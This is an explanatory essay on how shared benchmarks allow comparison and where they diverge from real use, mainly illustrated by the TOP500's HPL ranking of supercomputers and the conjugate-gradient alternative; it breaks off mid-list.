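# Shared benchmarks as a record of progress, and what they miss when the task is unlike real use

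## What a shared benchmark is and why its scores can be compared

A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule, which testers give to many systems to compare the results. Engineers use benchmarks to rank supercomputers, processors and databases. Governments use them to rate the fuel consumption of cars, and AI developers use them to report how well a new model recognises images or writes code. *Benchmarking Basics* (Kounev et al., 2020) traces the word to a mark on a workbench that showed whether a piece was too long or too short.

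Because every system is tested on the same task, a benchmark can compare products from different makers and years on one scale. But the task may be unlike the work people buy the products for. Scores can then rise year after year without the products getting any better at that work, and no one could tell from the scores alone.

### The basic terms

Suppose a consumer magazine tests dishwashers. For each model, it dries the same amount of egg yolk onto the same forty plates, runs them through the normal programme and counts how many come out clean. The plates, yolk, programme and counting rule make up the benchmark. The metric is the resulting number, here the share of clean plates.

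Two scores are comparable if the difference between them comes from the systems and not from how they were tested. A magazine's dishwasher scores would not be comparable if it tested one model with hard water and another with soft. In actual use, households wash burnt pans, wine glasses and plastic boxes, often badly stacked. This mix of jobs is the workload, and representativeness is how closely the benchmark's task resembles it.

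If the magazine repeats the test every year, the scores form a series, which readers take as a trend. The gap is the difference between the performance a score suggests and the performance measured in real use. A dishwasher that cleans 95% of the test plates but 70% of a family's dishes has a gap of 25 percentage points. Tuning to the test means changing a system so that its score rises more than its performance in real use. For example, a maker might learn that the magazine always uses egg and add a rinse that dissolves egg but does nothing for burnt cheese.

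A fixed task becomes a shared benchmark only when other people adopt it. Susan Elliott Sim, in *Benchmarking*, a set of slides on software research, excludes any evaluation that a single laboratory designs for itself, because a test becomes a standard only when a community accepts it. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, in *BetterBench* (2024), likewise define an AI benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a common framework. Jeremy Arnold, in *What is a Good Benchmark?* (2016), also includes the procedures around the benchmark program, such as rules for running it, peer review of the results and guidelines on how companies may quote them.

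### From equal conditions to comparable scores

The case for comparing scores is a short argument with three premises.

1. Every system performs the same task.
2. The same rule turns each performance into a score.
3. Somebody checks that the testers kept to the task and the rule.

It follows that a difference between two scores reflects a difference between the systems, apart from chance variation.

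Asking AI models identical questions is not enough to keep the task the same, because some models may already have been trained on those questions. Researchers call the presence of test questions or answers in the training data contamination. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt points out that developers now train models on huge collections of web pages, so testers no longer know what a given model was trained on. A worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training just before the test, which evens out the preparation.

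The scoring rule matters as much as the task. Suppose a computer takes 60 minutes to do a job, 48 of them calculating and 12 waiting for the disks, and engineers then fit a processor ten times as fast. If the rule measures the time taken to do the same job, the new machine needs 4.8 + 12 = 16.8 minutes and counts as 3.6 times as fast. If the rule instead measures the work done in 60 minutes, the new machine can spend 48 minutes on calculations that would have taken the old one 480. Provided the bigger job puts no extra load on the disks, the old machine would have needed 480 + 12 = 492 minutes, so the new one counts as 492/60 = 8.2 times as fast.

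Kounev et al. give general formulas for the speed-up when a part that takes up a share α of the running time becomes q times as fast. Under fixed work, the speed-up is 1/(1 − α + α/q), which can never exceed 1/(1 − α), a limit that engineers call Amdahl's law. Under fixed time, it is αq + (1 − α), which has no limit. Either rule is defensible, but scores in a ranking that mixed them would not be comparable.

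Results need checking because makers usually run the tests on their own products. In the 1980s database vendors invented their own tests and boasted about the results. Slides from a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, a conference of open-source developers, also mention the "DeWitt clause" of 1982, a licence term that forbids customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's approval. The industry founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988 to define common database tests and supervise their use. The TPC requires a certified auditor to approve results, while the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which tests processors and servers, relies on automatic checks and committee review. Justin Jaffray, who writes about databases, explains that such rules have to be strict because a public benchmark must convince outsiders even when the people running it badly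 want to win, whereas engineers who cheat on an in-house test fool only themselves.

Reuel and colleagues scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that most neither reported the statistical significance of results nor made the results easy to replicate. If repeated runs of the same model differ by three points, a buyer can't conclude from a two-point lead that one model is better than another.

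### What it takes to conclude that systems became more useful

Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to performance on the task. In his talk *The Art of Building a Good Benchmark*, Karl Huppler (2009), then chair of the TPC, illustrated the usual mistake with two imaginary colleagues, an engineer and a salesman. The engineer measures how much fuel a truck burns while idling, and the salesman infers from the result how fast the truck will go when fully loaded.

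The stronger conclusion also requires the relation between the score and real use to stay stable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) expresses the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A is the additional assumptions and I is the inference someone wants to draw. Bolder inferences require more assumptions. Inferring performance on new questions of the same kind from a score requires assuming that the sample of questions is large, properly drawn and independent of the models. Inferring an ability such as "image classification" also requires assuming that the test covers that ability and that other tests of it would give similar results. A claim about usefulness requires all of these assumptions, and also that the metric reflects what good and bad results are worth to the user and that the task fits the user's circumstances.

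In *What is a Benchmark?* (2025), Alex Gaynor says that a benchmark's result should stay the same if, and only if, performance in production will stay the same. He concedes that for many systems, no single benchmark can do this. For example, storing copies of frequently used data speeds up reading but slows down writing, so the same change helps some users and hurts others.

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer releases one machine a year for three years, and the machines score 100, 120 and 150 on the standard benchmark. Customers also count how many real jobs each machine finishes in a day.

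| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Real jobs per day if the ratio stays constant | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Real jobs per day if the maker tuned the third machine to the test | 50 | 60 | 60 |

In the constant case, each machine completes half as many jobs per day as its score suggests. Someone who took the scores literally would overestimate every machine's output by a factor of two, but would still correctly conclude that the third machine is the best and that output grew by 20% in the second year and 25% in the third. A gap of constant proportion, however large, doesn't change the ranking or the growth rates.

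In the tuned case, the score still rises by 25% in the third year, but real output stays the same because the ratio of output to score drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Real output equals the score times this ratio, so it changes by a factor of 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The ranking is also wrong, since the benchmark puts the third machine clearly ahead of the second even though customers get the same work from both.

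In a middle case, the third machine would finish 66 jobs a day, so the ranking would be correct but real growth would be 10% instead of 25%. Drift in the ratio can distort the growth rate even when it is too small to change the ranking. Machine learning shows a similar pattern. Hardt reports that the order of image-recognition models on one dataset largely carries over to others, but their accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka take this as a reason to base claims of progress on rankings, which have much better evidence behind them than absolute scores. That is sound advice for choosing between methods, but a ranking doesn't show how fast a technology is improving.

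The ratio can also drift without any tuning if the workload changes while the task stays fixed. Detecting this requires measuring real use separately and more than once, which seldom happens with AI. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of tests of common sense, describes the relation between academic scores and practical usefulness as still largely unmapped. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) propose measuring usefulness as a person's capability after using the system minus their capability before, for a stated user, goal and setting. They gathered 28 documented cases from education, medicine, law and software in which good scores went with poor results in practice. In one, a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis did well in internal validation but then missed 67% of sepsis cases. These cases show that gaps occur in many fields, but not how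 common they are or whether they are widening.

### Why simple tasks are easier to compare than realistic ones

Testing systems on real work is the obvious way to keep the gap small, but it is expensive. Weicker (2002), in *Benchmarking*, repeats the old saying that the best benchmark is the customer's own application, but explains that hardly anyone follows it because adapting the application to every computer under consideration would cost too much. Large realistic tests are expensive even when someone else has written them. One of the top results on TPC-C, a test of order processing, came from a system with more than 100 servers and 11,000 solid-state drives, at a cost of over $30 million. Simple tests are run more widely. Linpack, the calculation used to rank the world's supercomputers, has run on nearly every kind of machine, and Weicker observes that people use it to compare computers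 that will never run such code in real life.

Privacy is another obstacle. A realistic test of hospital or accounting software needs patient files or company ledgers, which their owners cannot share with competing vendors. Designers make up records instead, but these tend to lack the errors and oddities that cause trouble in practice.

Scores also depend on how answers are marked. A multiplication has one right answer, but a legal memo or a repair to a large program has many acceptable ones, and Sim includes whether a near miss should count in a list of questions a designer must settle. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that a score reflects only the properties that the scoring checks. If an assignment calls for a chart and the records behind it, but the marker looks only at the chart, the score is no evidence about the records. Checking everything would mean paying experts,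 who disagree with one another.

Real workloads also change over time. Databases grow as people use them, so the same query takes longer on Friday than it did on Monday. Huppler writes that designers may deal with this by running the program several times before the measurement starts, or by confining all updates to columns that no query reads, so that the changes cannot affect later results. He describes the warm-up runs as "Not real, but perhaps consistent". Regulators also give up some realism for consistency when they drive cars through a prescribed pattern of speeds in a laboratory, since no two journeys on the road are alike. Updating the task to match the current workload makes it representative again, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones unless statisticians link the two tests through systems that took both.

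### Gray's four criteria

In *The Benchmark Handbook*, a collection on database testing, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1993) wrote that a good benchmark should be relevant, portable, scalable and simple. A relevant benchmark measures systems on the typical operations of its field. A portable one is easy to run on many different systems, and a scalable one suits both small and large computers. A simple one is understandable, because people would have no reason to trust a benchmark they couldn't understand.

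Designers cannot fully achieve all of these qualities at once. Relevance conflicts with portability because real applications rely on features specific to the systems they run on. Huppler says that portable tests leave out custom and leading-edge features so they can run everywhere, and those features may be the ones a customer is paying for.

Portability can in turn make a benchmark less simple. The TPC publishes a written specification and lets each vendor build its own version of the test. This allows very different designs to compete, but the specification has to be detailed enough to close every loophole. According to Weicker, by 2002 the specification for TPC-C was 137 pages long, and the one for a later test, TPC-W, was 199. Scalability also conflicts with relevance. Kounev et al. observe that a benchmark should let a large server use all its resources, while real applications often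 cannot do so. A test that scales perfectly therefore makes large servers look better than they would in real use.

Relevance also involves a trade-off, since a test can be very informative about one use or somewhat informative about many. A slide from the TPC's *Benchmarks* states that the more general a benchmark is, the less useful it is for anything in particular. In *The Case for Application-Specific Benchmarking*, Seltzer, Krinsky and colleagues (1999) even denied that general-purpose benchmarks exist. They proposed measuring a system's basic operations separately and combining the results according to each customer's workload. This suits a customer choosing a machine, but it gives up the common number that shared benchmarks exist to provide, which lets everyone else follow a whole industry over the years.

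### Goals, disputes and Goodhart's law

Benchmarks also change the fields that use them. They set goals. Another slide, from the TPC's *Benefits and Liabilities*, gives the example of 10,000 transactions a minute at under $50 for each transaction per minute, and lists as an advantage that managers can understand such a figure. Benchmarks also settle disputes. *Database benchmarks*, the 2026 FOSDEM talk, credits the TPC's audited tests with ending the vendors' quarrels of the 1980s. Around the same time, the American defence research agency DARPA was tired of promises from AI researchers and needed to know whether its money was producing progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that the agency began to set common problems, with public data for building the systems and unseen data for judging them.

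Above all, benchmarks direct engineering effort, which casts doubt on the premise of a stable ratio. The economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, described the general problem in monetary policy. In the wording that Steele (1999) quotes in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Steele stresses that the regularity may have been genuine, but it depended on the institutions of its time, and the attempt to exploit it changes how people behave. Banks, for example, can invent new kinds of financial asset when the authorities restrict the old kinds. A University of Cambridge page on the law notes that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated it more generally, in the version most people know: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

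When Goodhart's law is applied to a benchmark, the regularity is the ratio between score and real use, and the pressure comes from everyone who wants to top the list. The ratio can fall without anyone cheating. A company that tries fifty designs and sells the one with the highest score tends to pick a design that happens to suit the test, even if its engineers never thought about the test. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat the law as a name for several distinct failures, which occur when people push a metric so far that improving it further is useless or harmful.

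Goodhart's law is a tendency whose strength depends on the task. Huppler distinguishes benchmarks that exercise the parts of a program most customers use from those that exercise its fringes. Engineers who chase a score on the first kind also speed up customers' own work, while effort spent on the fringes helps nobody. He names TPC-C, by then 17 years old, as a test that still gave designers useful guidance. The FOSDEM speaker, a board member of a council that runs tests for graph databases (which store networks of linked records), reported a 25-fold speed-up on those tests within four years. That figure alone doesn't show how much users gained, which depends on how closely the tests match their queries.

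## How the TOP500 has ranked supercomputers by one calculation since 1993

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers only by their speed on one benchmark, High Performance Linpack (HPL), and lists the fastest 500. A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors that work together on one problem, such as a weather forecast or the simulation of a nuclear explosion. In HPL, the problem is a very large system of equations.

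TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) traces the list to a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim in 1993. The organisers compiled a second list later that year, found it valuable to compare the two, and have published a new edition every June and November since. The 68th edition came out in November 2026.

### What the machine has to calculate

The task is to solve n linear equations with n unknowns. The system is dense, meaning that practically every unknown appears in every equation. The program fills in the coefficients with random numbers, so the answer has no practical use.

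The method is the one schoolchildren learn for solving two equations. To solve x + 2y = 5 and 4x + 2y = 8, the program finds the largest coefficient of x, which is 4, and moves that equation to the top. It then subtracts a quarter of the top equation from the other, which removes x and leaves 1.5y = 3. So y = 2, and the top equation then gives x = 1. Moving the largest coefficient to the top is called partial pivoting. Without it, the program might have to divide by a number close to zero, which would magnify rounding errors.

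With n equations, the program goes through the unknowns one by one in the same way. The multipliers it uses (such as the quarter above) form a triangular table, L, and the remaining coefficients form another, U. Multiplying L by U gives the original table with its rows reordered, which is why the method is called LU factorization.

The number of operations follows from the method. To remove one unknown from m remaining equations, the program has to change about m coefficients in each of m rows, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each. That makes 2m² operations. Adding these up for every m from n − 1 down to 1 gives about (2/3)n³. Working out the unknowns at the end takes only about 2n² more, which hardly matters when n is in the millions. The score is the number of operations divided by the time taken:

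score ≈ (2/3)n³ / t

For example, solving 25 million equations requires (2/3) × (2.5 × 10⁷)³ ≈ 1.04 × 10²² operations. A computer that runs at 2.198 exaflop/s (2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) finishes in about 4,740 seconds, or 79 minutes.

LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, achieved this speed and has led the list since June 2026. Its actual run was longer because its operators chose a bigger problem. Jack Dongarra, who co-wrote the original Linpack software and helps compile the TOP500, gives n = 37,647,359 in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). By the formula, that run took about four and a half hours. At eight bytes each, the coefficients alone fill 11.3 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory.

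The data file for the June 2026 list, by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), includes the problem size for each machine. The running times below follow from the formula.

| Machine | HPL score (exaflop/s) | Theoretical peak (exaflop/s) | Score as share of peak | Equations (millions) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% | 37.6 | 4 h 30 min |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% | 24.8 | 1 h 33 min |
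| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% | 24.8 | 2 h 6 min |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% | 28.8 | 4 h 22 min |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% | 22.5 | 2 h 7 min |

A supercomputer's theoretical peak is the speed it would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time. Manufacturers can calculate it without switching the machine on. El Capitan has a higher peak than LineShine, so a ranking by peak would put it first. Aurora's peak is 61% higher than JUPITER's, but their HPL scores are almost the same. Although HPL is an artificial calculation, buyers can learn from it how much of its peak speed a machine can sustain while also moving data between thousands of processors, which the specifications don't show.

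### The submission rules

The formula counts (2/3)n³ operations regardless of how many the machine performed, so a method that solved the equations with fewer operations would raise the score on the same hardware. In its call for participation, TOP500 (2026) rules out such methods by requiring LU factorization with partial pivoting and an operation count of (2/3)n³ plus terms of order n². The stated purpose is "a comparable set of performance numbers across all computers".

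The organisers explicitly exclude fast matrix multiplication, such as Strassen's method. A large LU factorization consists mostly of multiplying blocks of numbers. Multiplying two matrices, each divided into four blocks, ordinarily takes eight block multiplications, but the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven are enough. A machine that used his method once but received credit for all eight multiplications would appear up to 14% faster. Repeating the method within each block multiplication would inflate the score further.

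The rules also exclude low-precision calculations. HPL requires 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. A program could instead find a rough solution with 16-bit numbers, which modern chips process much faster, and then refine it until it is as accurate as the 64-bit one. This works well for many purposes, and the organisers allow it in a separate ranking, HPL-MxP. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists El Capitan at 16.7 exaflop/s in that ranking, about nine times its ordinary score, and LineShine at only 7.92, in fourth place behind El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier. Scores within each ranking are comparable, but the two rankings have different winners.

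The last exclusion concerns programs that imitate 64-bit arithmetic with integer operations, a technique over which specialists now disagree.

The TOP500's organisers want general-purpose systems that can solve a range of scientific problems and will stay in service for an extended period. They disqualify any machine built specifically for Linpack or mainly to rank high on the list, and any assembled just for the benchmark run. They also limit machines on manufacturers' own premises to 5% of each manufacturer's installed performance. Otherwise a company could fill the list with unsold machines, and the list would no longer reflect the market.

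Whether a supercomputer is "general purpose" is a matter of judgement, since no single measurement distinguishes a scientific computer from one built to top the list. The evidence that LineShine is general purpose is fairly good. Dongarra lists simulations of the climate, earthquakes, aircraft and the human brain, and says that teams using the machine made 14 submissions related to the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for large-scale scientific computing. However, his figures for these applications appear to come largely from the machine's builders and users.

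The TOP500's organisers check entries less thoroughly than the TPC audits database tests. They compare different sources of information, draw a random sample of the systems and ask each supplier to put them in touch with the site. They reserve the right to verify the Linpack results independently, but don't promise to do so for every entry. Some of the data looks doubtful. LineShine's entry gives 29.9 million equations as the size at which it reaches half its maximum speed, which is hard to believe because it implies that making the problem a fifth smaller halves the speed. The other leading machines have a zero in that field. These figures don't affect the ranking. A false score for a famous machine would be difficult to keep secret from the hundreds of people who work on it, though errors further down the list would attract less attention.

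### Growth since the 1970s

Linpack was originally a library of programs for solving equations. Its 1979 users' guide included an appendix listing how long various computers took to solve 100 equations, so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. The fastest was a Cray-1, at 14 million flop/s. LineShine's score is 157 billion times as high, equivalent to doubling every 15 or 16 months for almost half a century.

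Growth was very uneven. The table gives the leading machine's score every ten years from the first TOP500 list, and in 2026.

| June of | Leading machine | HPL score | Growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | CM-5 (US) | 59.7 gigaflop/s | |
| 2003 | Earth Simulator (Japan) | 35.9 teraflop/s | 600-fold |
| 2013 | Tianhe-2 (China) | 33.9 petaflop/s | 940-fold |
| 2023 | Frontier (US) | 1.19 exaflop/s | 35-fold |
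| 2026 | LineShine (China) | 2.198 exaflop/s | 1.8-fold in three years |

Each unit in the table is a thousand times the one before it. From 1993 to 2013 the top score nearly doubled every year on average, and from 2013 to 2026 it grew by about 38% a year. One machine can easily distort this comparison, but the combined score of all 500 also grew more slowly. It rose about 600-fold between 2003 and 2013, from 375 teraflop/s to 223 petaflop/s, and only 23-fold over the next decade, to 5.24 exaflop/s.

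The slowdown in the series is real, and too large to be explained by a dispute about any single entry. In June 2025 a headline on the *Top500* page of The Next Platform, a trade publication, said that even accelerators could not lift performance to the Moore's-law line, the trend expected if chips kept improving at their historical pace. Accelerators are chips that do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel, and most are graphics processors. Engineers usually explain the slowdown by the physics of chips. Until about 2005, smaller transistors also used proportionally less power, so each generation could run faster without getting hotter. Since then, more speed has mostly meant more chips and bigger electricity bills. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, as much as a small town. But we can't tell from the list alone how much of the slowdown comes from technology and how much from owners who no longer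 submit their new machines.

### What changed under the same name

The comparison with the Cray-1 is imperfect because the two machines performed different tasks. The original test used 100 equations, and testers had to run the Fortran program unchanged. Dongarra later added a version with 1,000 equations, for which programmers could write their own code, and then one that let them choose the number of equations. The TOP500 has always used scores from this last version.

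Keeping the problem at 100 equations would have made the benchmark meaningless. Solving them takes about 690,000 operations, which LineShine at full speed would finish in a third of a trillionth of a second. Sending a message over a single link of its network takes 1.07 microseconds, more than three million times longer. The machine could never divide up such a small problem, so all but one of its 13.8 million processor cores would be idle.

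Larger problems give higher scores because arithmetic grows faster than data. A system of n equations has n² coefficients and takes (2/3)n³ operations to solve, so a machine performs on average (2/3)n operations per coefficient, which is 67 for 100 equations and 25 million for LineShine's run. With more arithmetic per coefficient, the processors spend less time waiting for data. Operators therefore choose n so that the coefficients nearly fill the memory. Because the problem grows with the machine, much as in the fixed-time rule for speed-ups, the ceiling of Amdahl's law does not apply.

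The Cray-1 had a theoretical peak of 160 million flop/s, so its benchmark result of 14 million was about 9% of what the hardware could do. LineShine reaches 80% of a peak 17 billion times as high. Results grew by a factor of 157 billion between the two machines, and roughly a factor of nine of that comes from a problem and a program that suit the machine better. This is small beside the growth in peak speed, but it would be an enormous difference between two machines of the same year.

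The original Linpack worked through the table one column at a time, which was efficient when memory could keep up with processors. Processors later became much faster than memory, so HPL divides the table into blocks and performs many operations on each block before fetching the next. The mathematical method and the way of counting operations are fixed, but operators choose the size of the problem and the code, which may include parts written for their own chips. A score therefore reflects both the computer and the skill of the people who prepared the run. Operators may submit their best result. El Capitan's operators, for instance, raised its score from 1.742 to 1.809 exaflop/s a year after its debut.

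None of this makes the series since 1993 much less reliable, because every operator has had the same freedom and the same reason to use it. But the longer comparison back to the Cray-1 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Why the organisers keep HPL

The most obvious objection to HPL is that scientists rarely need to solve millions of dense equations. In most simulations, each quantity depends directly on only a few others, as the temperature at one point in the air depends on the temperatures next to it. Nearly all the coefficients are therefore zero, and the computer spends more time fetching numbers than calculating. In his report, Dongarra mentions a simulation of the human brain that ran at 24.4 petaflop/s on about four-fifths of LineShine, little more than 1% of the machine's HPL score of 2.198 exaflop/s. The comparison is a bit unfair, since much of the work in simulating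 nerve cells isn't floating-point arithmetic, but scientists still shouldn't expect their simulations to reach the HPL score.

The organisers know this, and now publish a ranking by a conjugate-gradient calculation alongside the HPL ranking. They have kept HPL as the main benchmark primarily to preserve historical trends. The project's aim, according to its call for participation, is "a reliable basis for tracking and detecting trends in high-performance computing". Scores on a new benchmark couldn't be compared with past HPL scores, and few of the machines from the 1990s still exist to run it. This is a strong reason to keep collecting HPL results, but the organisers could do that without using them to determine the main ranking.

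HPL is also a useful stress test, whether or not anybody publishes the result. A run like LineShine's keeps more than 20,000 nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine, under full load for hours, and the program checks the solution at the end. This is likely to expose a faulty memory chip or an unreliable cable, which the centre would rather find before scientists start using the machine.

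Finally, the public can understand the score. A single number for calculation speed fits into a headline, and governments that have spent hundreds of millions on a machine like to have one. But readers take the number to mean more than it does. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) calls LineShine the world's most powerful supercomputer, as most newspapers do with whichever machine leads the list. The result shows only that LineShine solves dense systems of linear equations faster than any other machine whose owner submitted a score. Dongarra himself writes in his report on the machine that future supercomputers will have to prove themselves by "useful scientific throughput".

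### Machines whose owners never submit

Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary, so a fast machine can be missing from the list because its owner chose not to take part.

The largest known gap in the list concerns China. In November 2019 China had 228 systems on it, nearly twice as many as the United States. Chinese centres then largely stopped submitting new machines. They gave no official reason, but the United States was restricting exports to Chinese supercomputing centres, including the one in Shenzhen, and listing their fastest computers publicly might have invited more restrictions. From 2021, experts outside China reported that it had two machines capable of more than an exaflop/s. Neither appeared on the list, which recorded the American Frontier as the first exascale computer in 2022. If those reports are right, the list dates the first exascale computer too late and credits it to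 the wrong country.

LineShine was thus a surprise. James (2026), in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, describes its debut as the end of years of Chinese absence, though only the leading machines had been absent. *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), a summary on the website of the Institute of Physics Belgrade, still counts 30 older Chinese systems on the list. By November the number had fallen to 18, according to Xinhua, against 163 for the United States. The number can fall even if China switches off no computers, because old machines drop off the bottom as the score required for 500th place rises. A country that doesn't submit new ones gradually disappears from the list.

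A single decision about whether to submit a machine can also strongly affect the totals. The combined score of the 500 machines rose 25% in about seven months, from 14.99 exaflop/s in November 2025 to 18.74 in June 2026. LineShine alone contributed 2.198. If its owners had withheld it, as other Chinese centres had withheld theirs, the total would have been about 16.5 exaflop/s and the increase 10%, even though the same computers would have existed.

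### The November 2026 list and the AI data centres

The November 2026 list changed unusually little. The top ten machines were the same as in June. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, compared with 45 a year earlier, and TOP500 (2026) called 27 the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". The Chinese comeback did not continue, as the organisers received no other big system from China. *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* ("The most boring TOP500 in history, but with a small Chinese surprise"), a Russian trade report by ServerNews (2026), identifies the surprise as a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators.

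The combined score grew by 4.4% to 19.57 exaflop/s. About two-fifths of the increase came from one new system, South Korea's HANGANG, which entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaflop/s. Scores rose more in the lower ranks than at the top. The score needed for 500th place rose by 7.3%, from 2.662 to 2.857 petaflop/s, and the score needed for the top 50 rose by 12%.

ServerNews concludes that the supercomputer market has matured, since the leaders of the TOP500 stay in place and few newcomers arrive. The organisers instead say that growth has shifted to "AI factories", and from capability systems, which can tackle a single enormous problem, to capacity systems, which handle many smaller jobs. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, quotes them through the American magazine Network World. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov,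 2026) also attributes the lack of new entries to AI data centres, which are absorbing the new hardware.

Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, support the organisers. According to 翁, the group estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and that the installed total exceeds the equivalent of 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Five American cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The combined HPL score of the TOP500, by contrast, grew by 31% in the year to November 2026.

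Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, allows a rough comparison of size. It scored 561.2 petaflop/s and, judging by its core count, contains about 14,400 H100s, which works out to 39 teraflop/s per chip. At that rate, matching the combined score of all 500 machines would take about 500,000 H100s, a little over 3% of Epoch AI's 15 million.

The AI data centres would not necessarily score thirty times as much on HPL as the entire list, because an "H100 equivalent" is a measure of AI computing, and training an AI model mostly requires arithmetic with 16 bits or fewer. Some newer AI chips sacrifice 64-bit arithmetic to do more low-precision arithmetic, and would do badly on HPL. SoftBank's CHIE-4, a Japanese machine with Nvidia's B200 chips, is only 21st on the June list with 0.135 exaflop/s, but it runs 24 times as fast when the rules permit lower precision. Epoch AI's figures are also estimates,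 whereas every HPL score comes from a run of the benchmark. But even if the true ratio were far below thirty, most of the world's large-scale computing capacity would be missing from the list.

Some cloud companies take part. Besides Eagle, the top 20 in June included machines from Nebius in the Netherlands and from Core42, which runs one in Buffalo. Eagle was the only one from a large American cloud company. A good HPL score has little value for a firm that rents out its chips by the hour or needs them to train its next model. The run takes the cluster away from paying work for hours, and engineers have to spend time preparing it. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls running HPL "a distraction" for privately held clusters. Scientific centres, however, have to justify their budgets to governments, and a place on the list helps.

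The TOP500 comparison between El Capitan and LineShine is still reliable because both ran HPL under the same rules. The list's combined score, however, has become a less reliable guide to how fast large-scale computing is growing. It was a reasonable guide in the 1990s, when most of the world's largest computers belonged to laboratories, universities and companies that were happy to submit them. The fastest-growing part of the industry now mostly doesn't submit its machines, so the 4.4% growth in half a year describes only the machines of those who still do.

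## Supercomputer tests closer to real workloads

The HPL ranking can mislead a scientist who wants to know which machine would run a particular simulation fastest, even among machines whose owners do submit results. The best-known critique came from inside the project. In *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, Dongarra and Heroux (2013) wrote that HPL's relevance to real applications had "become very low", and proposed a second benchmark to run alongside it. Michael Heroux worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory that runs large simulations.

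### Why HPL rankings stopped matching applications

According to Dongarra and Heroux, machines in the early 1990s ranked in much the same order on HPL as on full-scale scientific programs, so a manufacturer that redesigned its computer for a higher HPL score also made its customers' programs faster. By 2013 the two rankings had diverged, especially for simulations based on differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure vary across space and time. They give no correlation for either period, so this history rests on their long experience rather than on published figures.

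They explain the drift by contrasting two patterns of calculation. In dense arithmetic, which makes up nearly all of HPL, a program reads numbers that lie side by side in memory and performs so many operations on each batch that the next can arrive before it finishes. In irregular access, a program performs only an operation or two on each number, and the next number may lie anywhere in memory. Memory usually delivers eight numbers at a time, so a program that needs only one of them wastes seven-eighths of the memory's speed.

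Most applications combine dense arithmetic with irregular memory access, but HPL tests only dense arithmetic. This omission became serious when manufacturers added accelerators, which are far better than ordinary processors at dense arithmetic but gain much less on irregular access. Dongarra and Heroux give the example of Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which led the TOP500 in November 2012. Each of its 18,688 nodes had an ordinary processor with 32 gigabytes of memory and a graphics processor with 6 gigabytes. During the HPL run, the graphics processors held all the data and did all the floating-point calculations, so the run used at most 6 of each node's 38 gigabytes, or 16%.

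Scientists who moved an existing program to Titan typically ran everything on the ordinary processors first, then moved selected calculations to the graphics processors. In the early stages, the HPL score largely reflected the performance of graphics processors that their program hardly used.

Dongarra and Heroux expected the gap between HPL scores and performance on real applications to widen. They warned that the quickest way to reach an exaflop/s on HPL might be to build a machine that was very unattractive for real applications. They acknowledged that researchers were rewriting programs to use more dense arithmetic, which would narrow the gap, but thought that most programs would always need some irregular data access.

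### How the conjugate-gradient benchmark works

High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), the benchmark they proposed, also solves a large system of linear equations, but a sparse one. Nearly all the coefficients are zero, as in most simulations. Each equation links one point in a three-dimensional grid to its neighbors, so it has at most 27 nonzero coefficients, even if the grid has millions of points.

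The conjugate-gradient method starts with a guess and improves it in rounds. For example, it can find the steady temperatures a and b one third and two thirds of the way along a metal rod whose ends stay at 0° and 30°. Each temperature is the average of its two neighbours, so 2a − b = 0 and 2b − a = 30. The guess a = b = 0 satisfies the first equation, but the left side of the second is 30 too low. The program therefore moves in the direction (0, 30), calculates that half a step is best, and arrives at (0, 15).

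Now the second equation holds, but the first is off by 15. The next direction combines this error with a quarter of the previous direction, which gives (15, 7.5). The best step is two thirds of that, which adds 10 to a and 5 to b. This gives the exact solution, a = 10 and b = 20.

On a large grid, each round of HPCG has four steps:

1. The program multiplies the coefficients by the current direction, which means combining values from neighbouring points.
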